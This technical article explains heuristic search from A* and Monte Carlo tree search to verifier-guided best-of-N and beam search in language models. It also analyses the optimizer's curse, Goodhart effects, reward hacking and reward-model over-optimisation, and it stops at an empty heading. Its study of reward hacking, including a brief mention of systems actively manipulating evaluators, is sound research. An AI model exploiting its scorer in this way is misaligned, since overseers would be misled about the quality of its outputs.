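# Heuristic search in AI reasoning systems: safety risks and the trade-off with efficiency

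## How heuristic search works in planners and language models

Heuristic search is a family of AI methods for finding a good sequence of steps when there are too many sequences to try them all. A program builds partial solutions, estimates how promising each one is, and works mainly on those that look best. Route planners and game-playing programs have worked this way for decades. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to language models, which can write several lines of reasoning for one question while a second model scores them. These estimates make the search feasible, but they can differ from what people wanted, and the safety questions about search start with those differences.

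### States, costs and A*

The vocabulary of heuristic search comes from planning. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a delivery van standing in a certain town. An action, such as driving to a neighbouring town, changes the state into a successor state. A goal is any state that completes the task. Each action has a cost, in kilometres, minutes or money, and the path cost is the sum of these costs along a route. A heuristic estimates how promising a partial solution is. In planning, it usually gives each state a number, which is the estimated cost of reaching a goal from that state.

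Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, took cities joined by roads as their illustration. The straight-line distance from a city to the destination is easy to compute, and no road can be shorter, so it makes a natural heuristic. Their algorithm, A* (pronounced "A-star"), gives every state n that it reaches a number:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

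Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path to n found so far, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from n to the goal, so f(n) estimates the total cost of a path through n. The algorithm keeps a list of open states, which it has reached but not yet explored. At each step, it takes the open state with the smallest f. If that state is a goal, it stops and returns the path. Otherwise, it expands the state by generating its successors, computing f for each and adding them to the list. When it finds a cheaper path to a state it has already reached, it lowers that state's g and, if the state has already been expanded, puts it back on the list.

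A map with four places illustrates this. From the start S, the distance is 1 to town A and 4 to town B. The goal G is a further 6 from A and 1 from B, so the route through A has length 7 and the route through B has length 5. Suppose the heuristic gives h(A) = 5 and h(B) = 1. After expanding S, the algorithm has f(A) = 1 + 5 = 6 and f(B) = 4 + 1 = 5, so it expands B and reaches G with g = 5. The remaining distance at the goal is zero, so f(G) = 5. This is the smallest value on the list, and the algorithm stops with the best route. It never needs to expand A, because the heuristic doesn't overestimate the remaining distance, so f(A) = 6 means that no route through A can be shorter than 6.

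If the heuristic is wrong only about B and gives h(B) = 4, then f(B) = 8 and the algorithm expands A first. This yields G at a cost of 7, which is less than 8, so the algorithm stops and returns that route. Nothing in the run signals an error, because the route is valid and its cost is added up correctly, but the lower-cost route stays on the list, unexplored. A smaller error, such as h(B) = 2, would do no harm, because f(B) would be 6 and the algorithm would expand B before accepting a route of cost 7.

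### Admissibility and the price of speed

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. Hart and colleagues proved that A* with an admissible heuristic always returns a lowest-cost path, provided that every action costs at least some fixed positive amount. Until the algorithm stops, the open list contains some state n that lies on a lowest-cost path and whose g(n) is correct. Because h(n) does not exceed the true remaining cost, f(n) does not exceed the cost of the best path. A goal reached by a higher-cost path has a larger f, so the algorithm expands n first. The overestimate for B broke this argument because f(B) was 8, although B lay on the best path, whose cost was 5.

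Setting h to zero everywhere is admissible but doesn't guide the search, which then expands states in order of their cost from the start. The closer an admissible heuristic is to the true cost, the fewer states A* generally expands. Hart and colleagues also gave conditions under which no algorithm with the same guarantee and the same information can expand fewer. The main condition is consistency, which requires that no step lower the estimate by more than the step's cost.

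Even the smallest possible number of expanded states can be too many. Weighted A*, which dates from 1970, orders the open list by g(n) + w × h(n), with a weight w greater than 1. *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) notes that the weight makes states near the goal look more attractive, so the search heads towards the goal instead of comparing many routes. The first solution found may not be the cheapest, but with an admissible heuristic it costs at most w times the optimum. A small change to the earlier proof shows this. The state n on a cheapest path has priority g(n) + w × h(n), which is at most w × (g(n) + h(n)), and so at most w times the optimal cost. The algorithm will therefore take n before any goal that costs more than that.

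The four-place map shows how the loss arises. Suppose h(B) is still 1, but a weaker heuristic gives h(A) = 0, which is also admissible. With a weight of 4, A has priority 1 and B has priority 4 + 4 = 8. The search expands A, finds a path to the goal with cost 7 and returns it. That is 1.4 times the optimum, well within the permitted factor of 4. The weight turns a correct estimate for B into the same overestimate that caused the earlier problem, but here the user chose the weight and knows how far from optimal the result can be.

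Weighted A* seldom returns a solution as costly as its weight permits. Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, ran it on 568 problems from planning competitions, with six heuristics and weights from 1.2 to 16. For five of the six heuristics the median solution was optimal at every weight, and for the sixth the median cost never rose above 1.1 times the optimum. In a small example that they built by hand, the best route costs 20 and a weight of 10 permits a cost of 200, but the search returns a route that costs 22. The competition sample leans towards easy problems, because it includes only those that every combination of heuristic and weight solved within half an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory. On sliding-tile puzzles, pancake-sorting puzzles and vehicle routing, the median solution was worse than optimal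 from a weight of 2 upwards, though the largest departures from the optimum were smaller than in the competition problems.

Focal search, which *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) describes along with a faster variant, uses an admissible heuristic to bound the plan's cost and a separate rule to choose which state to expand next. The program computes f for every open state using this heuristic and marks as eligible each state whose f is within a factor w of the smallest. It may then choose among the eligible states by any rule, including a learned estimate with no guarantee. A poor rule wastes time, but it cannot push the plan's cost past the bound.

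### Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

A* keeps every state it passes over on the open list and can return to it later. In the run with the wrong h(B), B stayed on the list with f = 8. If the road from A to the goal had cost 9 instead of 6, the algorithm would have returned to B and found the best route. Beam search can't return to the states it drops, but it uses a fixed budget of memory and time. At each depth, it extends a handful of partial solutions, scores the results, keeps the best few and deletes the rest. With room for only one partial solution, it would have deleted B at the first step, whatever the cost of the road from A.

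Games pose another difficulty. Few positions in chess or Go come with a cheap and trustworthy estimate of who will win, so Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds its estimates up by trial. It repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree of positions it has already examined, choosing one action at each level, until it reaches a position it has not visited.
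2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Simulation: it estimates the value of the new position, in the original method by playing random moves to the end of the game and noting the result. A handwritten heuristic or a neural network can supply the number instead.
4. Backpropagation: it passes the result back up the path, adding one visit to each position on the way and updating that position's average result.

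Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, treat expansion and simulation as one step, but the procedure is the same. For selection they describe the most widely used rule, UCT (short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). In state s it chooses the action a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c × √( ln n(s) / n(a) )

where Q(a) is the average result so far of the position that a leads to, n(s) counts the visits to s, n(a) counts the visits to that next position, and c is a constant that the user sets. The square root is a bonus for neglect. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times, 80 of them followed by a move that averages 0.6 and 20 by a move that averages 0.5. With c = 1 the values are about 0.84 and 0.98, so the program tries the weaker-looking move again. With c = 0.1 they are about 0.62 and 0.55, and it stays with the favourite.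 In two-player games the program flips the sign of the averages at alternate levels, since what is good for one side is bad for the other. When the budget runs out, it plays the move with the best average.

UCT has a weaker guarantee than A*. It identifies the best action if it has unlimited trials, but Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a worst-case result in which the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. A program that stops after a limited time has only the averages from its trials, with no guarantee of how close they are to the true values.

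### Carrying the parts over to language models

A language model works through a mathematics problem by writing a series of steps and then an answer. Each element of a planning problem has a counterpart in this process.

| Part | Route planner | Language model on a mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|
| State | The town the van is in | The question and the reasoning written so far |
| Action | Drive to a neighbouring town | Write one more step |
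| Successor | The next town | The partial solution with that step added |
| Goal | The destination | A complete solution that ends in an answer |
| Heuristic | Straight-line distance | A verifier's score |

Language model search differs from classical heuristic search in important ways. A program can list every road out of a town on a map, but not every sentence a model might write next. It samples a few instead, so the search cannot reach a good step that the model does not propose. The program also usually maximises a score rather than adding up a path cost. It can tell when a solution is finished but not, in general, whether the answer is right. A trained verifier's scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so they have no equivalent of admissibility, and A*'s guarantee does not carry over.

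A verifier is a model that scores the correctness or promise of a language model's reasoning. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used the two common kinds. An outcome value model (OVM) estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. They trained one for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem and labelling each solution only by whether its final answer was correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step, in principle by whether that step is correct.

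A score for whether a step is correct need not agree with a score for how likely it is to lead to the right answer, since a correct step can lead nowhere and a flawed one can still precede the right answer. In practice, a high PRM score may mean either that the step is valid or that solutions that begin like this tend to come out right, depending on how the training steps were labelled. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verifiers, distinguishes labels that record correctness, often from human annotators, from labels that estimate the chance of a right answer by finishing the solution many times from that step. It places Math-Shepherd, the dataset on which Yu and colleagues trained their PRMs, in the second group.

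### Four ways to search over answers

The simplest method is repeated sampling, which draws many complete answers to the same question from the base distribution, meaning the model's outputs before any selection. The usual measure is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.1, sixteen attempts contain a correct one about 81% of the time. Efficiency here means reaching a given coverage with few complete solutions. To return an answer, the system must still pick a correct sample. If no verifier is available, it can take a majority vote over the final answers, which takes little extra computation but fails when the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

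Best-of-N draws N complete answers, has a verifier score each, and returns the one with the highest score. Its accuracy cannot exceed the coverage of the N samples, and how close it comes depends on the verifier. A PRM scores each step, so best-of-N also needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose one solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and another's all score 0.7. The second ranks higher if the rule uses the weakest step, but the first ranks higher if it uses the product of the scores or the last step. Liu and colleagues report that the best rule may depend on how the PRM was designed. An efficient best-of-N gets the most accuracy from the total computation used to write and score answers. Some verifiers write a critique before giving a score, and the survey cites work in which using the same computation to generate more candidate answers helped more.

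Step-level beam search uses the verifier before the answers are complete. In the version Yu and colleagues describe, the model proposes K candidates for the next step, the verifier ranks the partial solutions, and the search keeps the best b. The model then writes K/b continuations of each. With K = 64 and b = 8, the model generates 64 candidates at every step and the search discards 56. The method is efficient if it discards bad partial solutions early and so reaches a correct answer with fewer finished solutions.

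Beam search guided by an OVM helps when few solutions are sampled. With one finished solution per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model using it solved 23 percentage points more of the level 2 problems in MATH than it did with a single unguided attempt, and 7 points more of the level 5 problems, which are the hardest. The advantage shrinks and then reverses as both methods receive more samples. The comparison also counts only finished solutions, but beam search considered eight candidates for every step it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as the unguided attempt, and running the OVM took additional time. For a user who pays for computation rather than per finished answer, eight unguided attempts would be a more useful comparison.

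Tree search, usually some form of MCTS, lets the program return to a branch it had left. Each node is a partial solution, and the simulation step either completes it and scores the result or uses a verifier's estimate directly. An efficient search reaches a correct answer with few expansions and simulations. Each of these may require generating a lot of text, and every round of selection depends on earlier results, which limits how much can run in parallel. Liu and colleagues recommend greedy and beam methods, which never revisit a decision, when a quick reply matters, and backtracking methods for complex tasks in which an early mistake would invalidate every later step.

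### Proxy score and true value

Each of these methods maximises a number called the proxy score. People care about the true value, which is whether the proof is valid or whether they would want the plan carried out. The proxy score and the true value can differ in both planners and language models, but the damage differs. In A*, the heuristic determines only the order in which the program examines states. When the program reports a route, it also reports the route's exact total length. The wrong h(B) led to a route that was longer than necessary but still reached the goal.

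Best-of-N returns the solution that the verifier scores highest. If the verifier gives 0.95 to a wrong solution and 0.90 to a right one, the program returns the wrong one, and no later step catches the mistake. An exact checker prevents many of these errors. In automated theorem proving, a formal proof checker can test every sample, so a problem counts as solved once any sample passes. Most questions people ask language models have no such checker.

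Even when a planner calculates costs exactly, its optimal plan may be a bad one, because the chosen cost function may leave out something people care about. For example, the delivery route that takes the fewest minutes may run past a school at closing time. An admissible heuristic doesn't prevent this, because admissibility only guards against errors in the estimate of the remaining cost.

### Search outside the model and inside it

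In the methods described so far, an ordinary program outside the language model runs the search. It stores the list of candidates, calls the model for new steps, calls the verifier for scores, and determines which candidates to delete. An engineer can read the list, replace the verifier, or lower N from 64 to 4.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and its successors do something like search within a single response. Reinforcement learning has trained them to produce long chains of reasoning, in which a model may try an approach, check it, find a contradiction and start again. It is an open question whether this is search in the strict sense, since the model may have no explicit list of alternatives or separate scoring function. Its checking can also be poor. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which strong models struggled to correct their own answers without outside feedback, in part because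 their verification was unreliable. Developers can also run best-of-N over a reasoning model's answers, which adds an outer search to the one inside each response. Engineers can inspect the settings of only the outer search. For the inner one, they can cap the length of the text and read what the model wrote, but no log gives a numerical value for whatever estimate led the model to switch approaches.

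## Why picking the highest score selects for the scorer's mistakes

A verifier can be accurate on average, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out, and still overrate the answers that a search returns. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, and an answer can score highest either because it is good or because the verifier overrated it. The more answers the system compares, the more likely it is that the verifier has badly overrated one of them.

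### The optimizer's curse

This problem is older than language models. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies it in decision analysis, where an organisation estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the error for each option averages zero, the chosen option is worth less, on average, than its estimate.

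The effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good. Suppose that every true value is 0 and that each estimate is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's finding that the highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with 10. With 100 options, it averages 2.51. The chosen option is still worth 0, so each average is entirely overestimation.

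Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that does not depend on the bell curve. In it, the winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Which option is best does not depend on the estimates, so the best option's error averages zero, and the winner's error must average zero or more.

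The overestimate shrinks as the options differ more in value. Smith and Winkler gave three options the true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, with the same noise as before. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* reports that the winner's average overestimate falls from 0.85 at Δ = 0 to 0.54 at Δ = 1, 0.21 at Δ = 2 and 0.07 at Δ = 3. (The original article gave 0.22 for Δ = 1 because of a simulation error.) Over the same range, the chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 98%. One language model's answers to the same question may well be close in quality, which would put best-of-N closer to the Δ = 0 case, where the overestimate is largest.

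Errors that all the options share matter less than errors that differ from one option to the next. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always err in the same direction, it is too high only half the time, and the average overestimate disappears. Similarly, a verifier that adds 0.2 to every score does not change which answer best-of-N returns.

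### Noise and Goodhart's law

A winner that disappoints can still be the best available choice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much of a high score is real when the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. If the noise averages zero, then

expected true value = m + (score − m) × V / (V + E)

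where m is the average true value, V is the variance of the true values (the square of their standard deviation) and E is the variance of the noise. With m = 0 and V = E = 1, exactly half of any score is real. The best of 10 answers then has an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. For the best of 100, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. The gap between score and value widens, but the answer keeps getting better.

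Under the same formula, the answer with the top score can be the wrong choice. Suppose answer A is easy to judge and has a noise variance of 1, while answer B is a long, intricate proof with a noise variance of 4. If A scores 1 and B scores 2, the expected true value is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, but best-of-N returns B. When some scores are less reliable than others, choosing by raw score favours the answers that the evaluator is worst at judging. Smith and Winkler proposed pulling each estimate towards its prior expected value, and pulling the unreliable ones harder. This requires probabilities for the true values and the errors, and Ben-Haim asks where those would come from.

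Gao and colleagues treat such noise as one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which has four kinds:

- Regressional: the score contains noise, so part of any high score is luck.
- Extremal: the score tracks quality among ordinary answers but not among extreme ones. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, the evaluator may go on preferring length past the point where it helps.
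- Causal: the score depends on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: the system under evaluation actively manipulates the score.

Independent bell-curve noise cannot by itself make the true value fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues observed such falls and attributed them mainly to extremal Goodhart effects. They did not expect adversarial effects, because they considered their models too weak to manipulate an evaluator.

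### The mathematics of best-of-N

To calculate when the true value falls, we need to know which answers best-of-N favours. The method uses only the ranking of the scores, so replacing each score with its percentile does not change the winner. A proxy score of 0.95 then means the answer outscores 95% of what the model would produce without selection. If ties are rare, the proxy scores of answers produced without selection are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

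The winner scores below x only if all N answers do, and the probability of that is x^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's score:

density at x = N x^(N−1)

The average of this distribution is N/(N+1), so the expected proxy score is 0.5 for a single answer, 0.8 for the best of four and 0.985 for the best of 64.

The standard measure of how far selection has moved the outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the new distribution, after selection, with the base distribution. Each output has a ratio, its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the base distribution. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over outputs drawn from the new distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

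For best-of-N the base density is 1 everywhere, so the logarithm at score x is log N + (N−1) log x. The average of log x over winners is −1/N, which gives

KL divergence = log N − (N−1)/N

This comes to 0.64 nats at N = 4 and 3.17 at N = 64, and reaching 10 takes about 60,000 samples. The figure doesn't measure quality. Picking the longest of 64 answers moves the distribution exactly as far as picking the most accurate.

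### A scorer that fails only at the top

Suppose an answer's true value equals its proxy score up to 0.95 and is 0 above that. The evaluator's scores are exactly right for 95% of the base distribution. The other 5% are worthless answers that happen to have the features it rewards, so they get the highest scores.

To find the expected true value, multiply the true value x by the density N x^(N−1) and integrate from 0 to 0.95. Scores above 0.95 contribute nothing. The result is

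expected true value = N/(N+1) × 0.95^(N+1)

| N | Expected proxy score | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the winner is worthless | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 5% | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 10% | 0.572 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 19% | 0.619 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 1.20 | 34% | 0.560 |
| 14 | 0.933 | 1.71 | 51% | 0.432 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 96% | 0.035 |

With a few samples, selection mostly picks better answers from the range where the evaluator is accurate. But a worthless answer wins if even one appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N. From N = 5 onwards, the added risk outweighs the added gain, and from N = 14 the user would do better to take the model's first answer. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone who monitors only that score sees steady progress.

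With a better evaluator, the decline begins at a larger number of samples. If the evaluator fails on the top fraction ε of answers, the expected true value peaks near N = 1/√ε. With ε = 0.001 instead of 0.05, it peaks at 0.938 with 31 samples and does not drop below that of a single draw until N = 693. Making the failures 50 times rarer allows only about eight times as many samples before the decline begins. If the overrated answers were harmful, with a true value of −1 instead of 0, the peak in the original example would move from four samples to two.

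The evaluator in the example would score 95% on an accuracy test using ordinary outputs, and nobody could tell from that score alone that 64 samples are far too many. In their survey of verifiers, Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy at telling good answers from bad may not match performance in best-of-N selection. They also report that many reward models (models trained to score answers) become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning is unfamiliar.

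### How general the single peak is

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to establish how general this rise and fall is. Their theorem concerns selection methods with one adjustable setting, such as N, and it rests on three assumptions:

- Raising the setting shifts probability towards higher proxy scores throughout the range. Formally, the density at the higher setting divided by the density at the lower one must increase with the score x. For best-of-N with N₂ larger than N₁, this ratio is (N₂/N₁) × x^(N₂−N₁), which does increase.
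- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting is continuous and increases with x. For best-of-N the rate is 1/N + log x.
- The true value is never negative and has an upper limit. Any rating scale with two ends satisfies this once a constant is added.

The theorem then states that the expected true value has at most one turning point as the setting increases, which leaves four regimes. In steady improvement, more selection always helps. In reward hacking, the true value rises to a peak and then falls, as in the worked example, and the setting at the peak is the hacking threshold. In reward grokking, a term from Khalaf and colleagues, the true value falls and then rises. This could happen if a verifier scored polished wrong answers above rough correct ones but gave its highest scores only to correct ones. In immediate decline, any selection makes the answers worse.

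The theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows for steady improvement. If answers with higher proxy scores are never worse on average, increasing N never makes the chosen answer worse on average. This was the case for bell-curve noise.

The theorem is also too broad as stated. Let the true value be 1 for proxy scores between 0.5 and 0.8 and for those above 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. All three assumptions hold, yet the expected true value is 0.30 at N = 1, 0.39 at N = 2, 0.03 at N = 20 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The conclusion does hold when the true value, plotted against the proxy score, changes direction at most once. The worked example meets this condition, but a trained verifier might not. An engineer who sees the expected true value start to fall as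 N grows therefore can't be sure that it won't recover, or that it will keep rising if it does.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy score agree with the true value except at the top of the range, where they reversed the relationship. As N grew, the true value under best-of-N rose and then fell. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Some of these runs showed the same rise and fall. When a proxy conflicts with the true value from the start, they note, the best policy is not to select at all. HedgeTune, their algorithm for locating the hacking threshold, needs a sample of answers whose true values are known.

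### Why rare, large errors matter

The outcome of heavy selection also depends on how often the evaluator makes extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and compares heavy-tailed errors with light-tailed ones. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as an error that follows a bell curve is.

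Suppose the true value follows a standard normal distribution and the error is independent of it. If the error is also standard normal, a total score above 10 is extremely rare. The true value and the error usually contribute about 5 each to such a score, because two values near 5 are far more probable together than one near 10 and one near 0. Now suppose instead that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. An error above 10 then occurs once in 100 answers, while a true value above 10 occurs less than once in 10²² answers. Almost every score above 10 comes from an ordinary answer with a huge error, and the average true value of such answers is only about 0.2. Above a score of 100, it is about 0.02. Scores above 10 are also easy to find, since the best of 100 samples exceeds 10 about two times in three.

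Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of both results for a system that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold, which resembles best-of-N with a large N. Both versions assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value of accepted answers to what it would be without selection, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

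When error is heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence does not limit how much error can raise the average score. Suppose again that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and that a model behaves normally 99.9% of the time but otherwise produces an answer with an error above 10,000. Its average score rises by at least 10, although its answers are no better. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is about 0.01 nats, roughly a twentieth of that of best-of-2. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores there are always such models, with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Best-of-N cannot behave this way, because it raises the probability of any answer by at most a factor of N, but a system trained to maximise its score could in principle.

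Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. They plotted the models' scores for tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a chat model. The distributions looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case with random text. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but it was very improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the test covered only two models, one small and one medium-sized.

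Light-tailed error is not enough to make selection safe. In the worked example, no score can exceed 1, so no error can be extreme, yet the true value still falls almost to zero. The example breaks the other condition, that error be independent of an answer's quality, because the evaluator's large errors all fall on worthless answers. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. Independent heavy-tailed error returns the true value to its starting level, but error that depends on quality can push it lower.

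### Measurements on reward models

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure over-optimisation of reward models systematically. Tracking the true value with human judges would have required an enormous number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then selected answers by the proxy score while recording the gold score.

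The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain over the base distribution followed

gain = d × (α − β d), where d = √(KL divergence)

and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β, so the KL divergence at which all the benefit has gone is four times the KL divergence at the peak. If the peak were at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, it would take 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples, to lose the whole gain. This is a much gentler decline than in the worked example, where 14 samples were enough.

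The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model. With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and fell less afterwards. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less, because they were better to begin with. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as it did with the smaller model.

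A repeat of the experiment used reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to produce answers with higher proxy scores. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time following d × (α − β log d). Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation under the two methods.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to training methods that learn from preferences without building a separate reward model, and found that over-optimisation occurs there too. With GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

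Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the constants depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one for the peak. They proved that, when true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With plentiful data that term is K, and the bound is close to what perfect selection achieves: for the best of 100 it allows a gain of 2.69σ, and a flawless evaluator would gain 2.51σ. With scarce data the second term is smaller, and extra selection adds nothing to the limit. Because the KL divergence of best-of-N grows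 like log N, N should grow no faster than roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they found the N, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. The height of the peak grew in line with √(log M), and the fit stayed close when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

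Aouad and colleagues report the heights of the peaks, so their results do not show whether newer reward models decline as gently beyond the peak as those of 2022. Like Gao and colleagues, they used one reward model to stand in for people. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the difference between the labels people give and what they want. The proxy and gold models are also similar in kind, which may matter because if they share a mistake, an answer that exploits it gets a high score from both, and the experiment counts it as an improvement.

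## When more search gives worse answers

Best-of-N uses its evaluator once, after the answers are complete. Game-playing programs and beam search use theirs at every step, and each evaluation affects what they examine next. An early error can grow as the search continues, or it can eliminate the right answer before the search reaches it. Extra computation can then make the results worse, as researchers have found in games, machine translation and language-model reasoning.

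### How minimax passes errors upward

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game. It looks a fixed number of plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), scores the positions there with a heuristic, and carries the scores back to the current position by a rule called minimax. Under this rule, a position takes the highest score among its successors if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. Deeper search gave better moves in chess, as programmers expected, but around 1980 Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl analysed simple model games in which it made decisions worse. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

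Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, describes one such model. Every position offers b moves and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. For the share of lost positions, k, to be the same at every depth, k must equal (1 − k)^b. The heuristic misjudges a position with a small probability p, independently of its other errors.

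The chance of error one ply further up depends on the position:

- In a lost position, all b successors are won for the opponent. If the heuristic misjudges any one of them, the position looks won, so the chance of error is about b × p.
- In a won position with a single winning move, only an error about that move matters, so the chance is about p.
- In a won position with several winning moves, the heuristic would have to misjudge all of them at once, which is rare enough to ignore.

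Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

error one ply up = p × b k / (1 − k)

Each ply of search multiplies the error rate by 1.24 when there are two moves per position, 1.97 when there are 10 and 2.82 when there are 40. With 40 moves, a heuristic that is wrong once in a thousand positions gives a value that is wrong about 6% of the time after four plies. Most of the added error comes from lost positions, where minimax takes the best of b evaluations, one for each move, and so repeats the optimizer's curse at every level.

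Beal recounts two results by Nau from the same period. Nau proved that deeper search gives worse evaluations in an infinite class of game trees. He also described a game with a random starting arrangement in which a program with a reasonable heuristic played worse the further it looked ahead.

### Three factors behind the pathology

In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues used simulations and real games to find out when the pathology occurs. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, three factors matter most.

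The branching factor is the number of moves per position. A larger branching factor gives minimax more evaluations to choose from, and so more chances to pick a mistaken one.

Local similarity is the degree to which nearby positions have the same true value. In Pearl's model games, the values of the final positions are independent of one another, so similarity is low. In most real games, a player who is winning will still be winning after many of the available moves, so misjudging one of those moves does no harm.

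Granularity is the number of distinct values the heuristic can give. If the heuristic can only label positions as wins or losses, every error mistakes a win for a loss or a loss for a win. On a finer scale, a small error often leaves the ranking of the moves unchanged. Pathology is worst when there are many moves, similarity is low and the heuristic is coarse.

Beal had already shown how much similarity can help. He changed his model so that all the successors of a position have the same value in a fraction f of cases. With 16 moves per position, lookahead increases errors when f is zero but reduces them once f exceeds about 0.3. At f = 0.7, his formula implies that each extra ply cuts the error rate by a factor of about seven on average.

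He then measured the clustering fraction, f, in the chess ending of king and pawn against king, for which complete data exist. With the pawn on the rook's file, 17,773 positions had successors that all shared one value, whereas random placement would have produced about 5,000. Depending on the pawn's file, f was between 0.7 and 0.8, which is high enough for lookahead to help at any branching factor he considered.

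Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, offered another explanation, which doesn't require the game to have any special structure. The pathology disappears if the heuristic is more reliable in the positions that a deeper search reaches.

### Critical win-loss games

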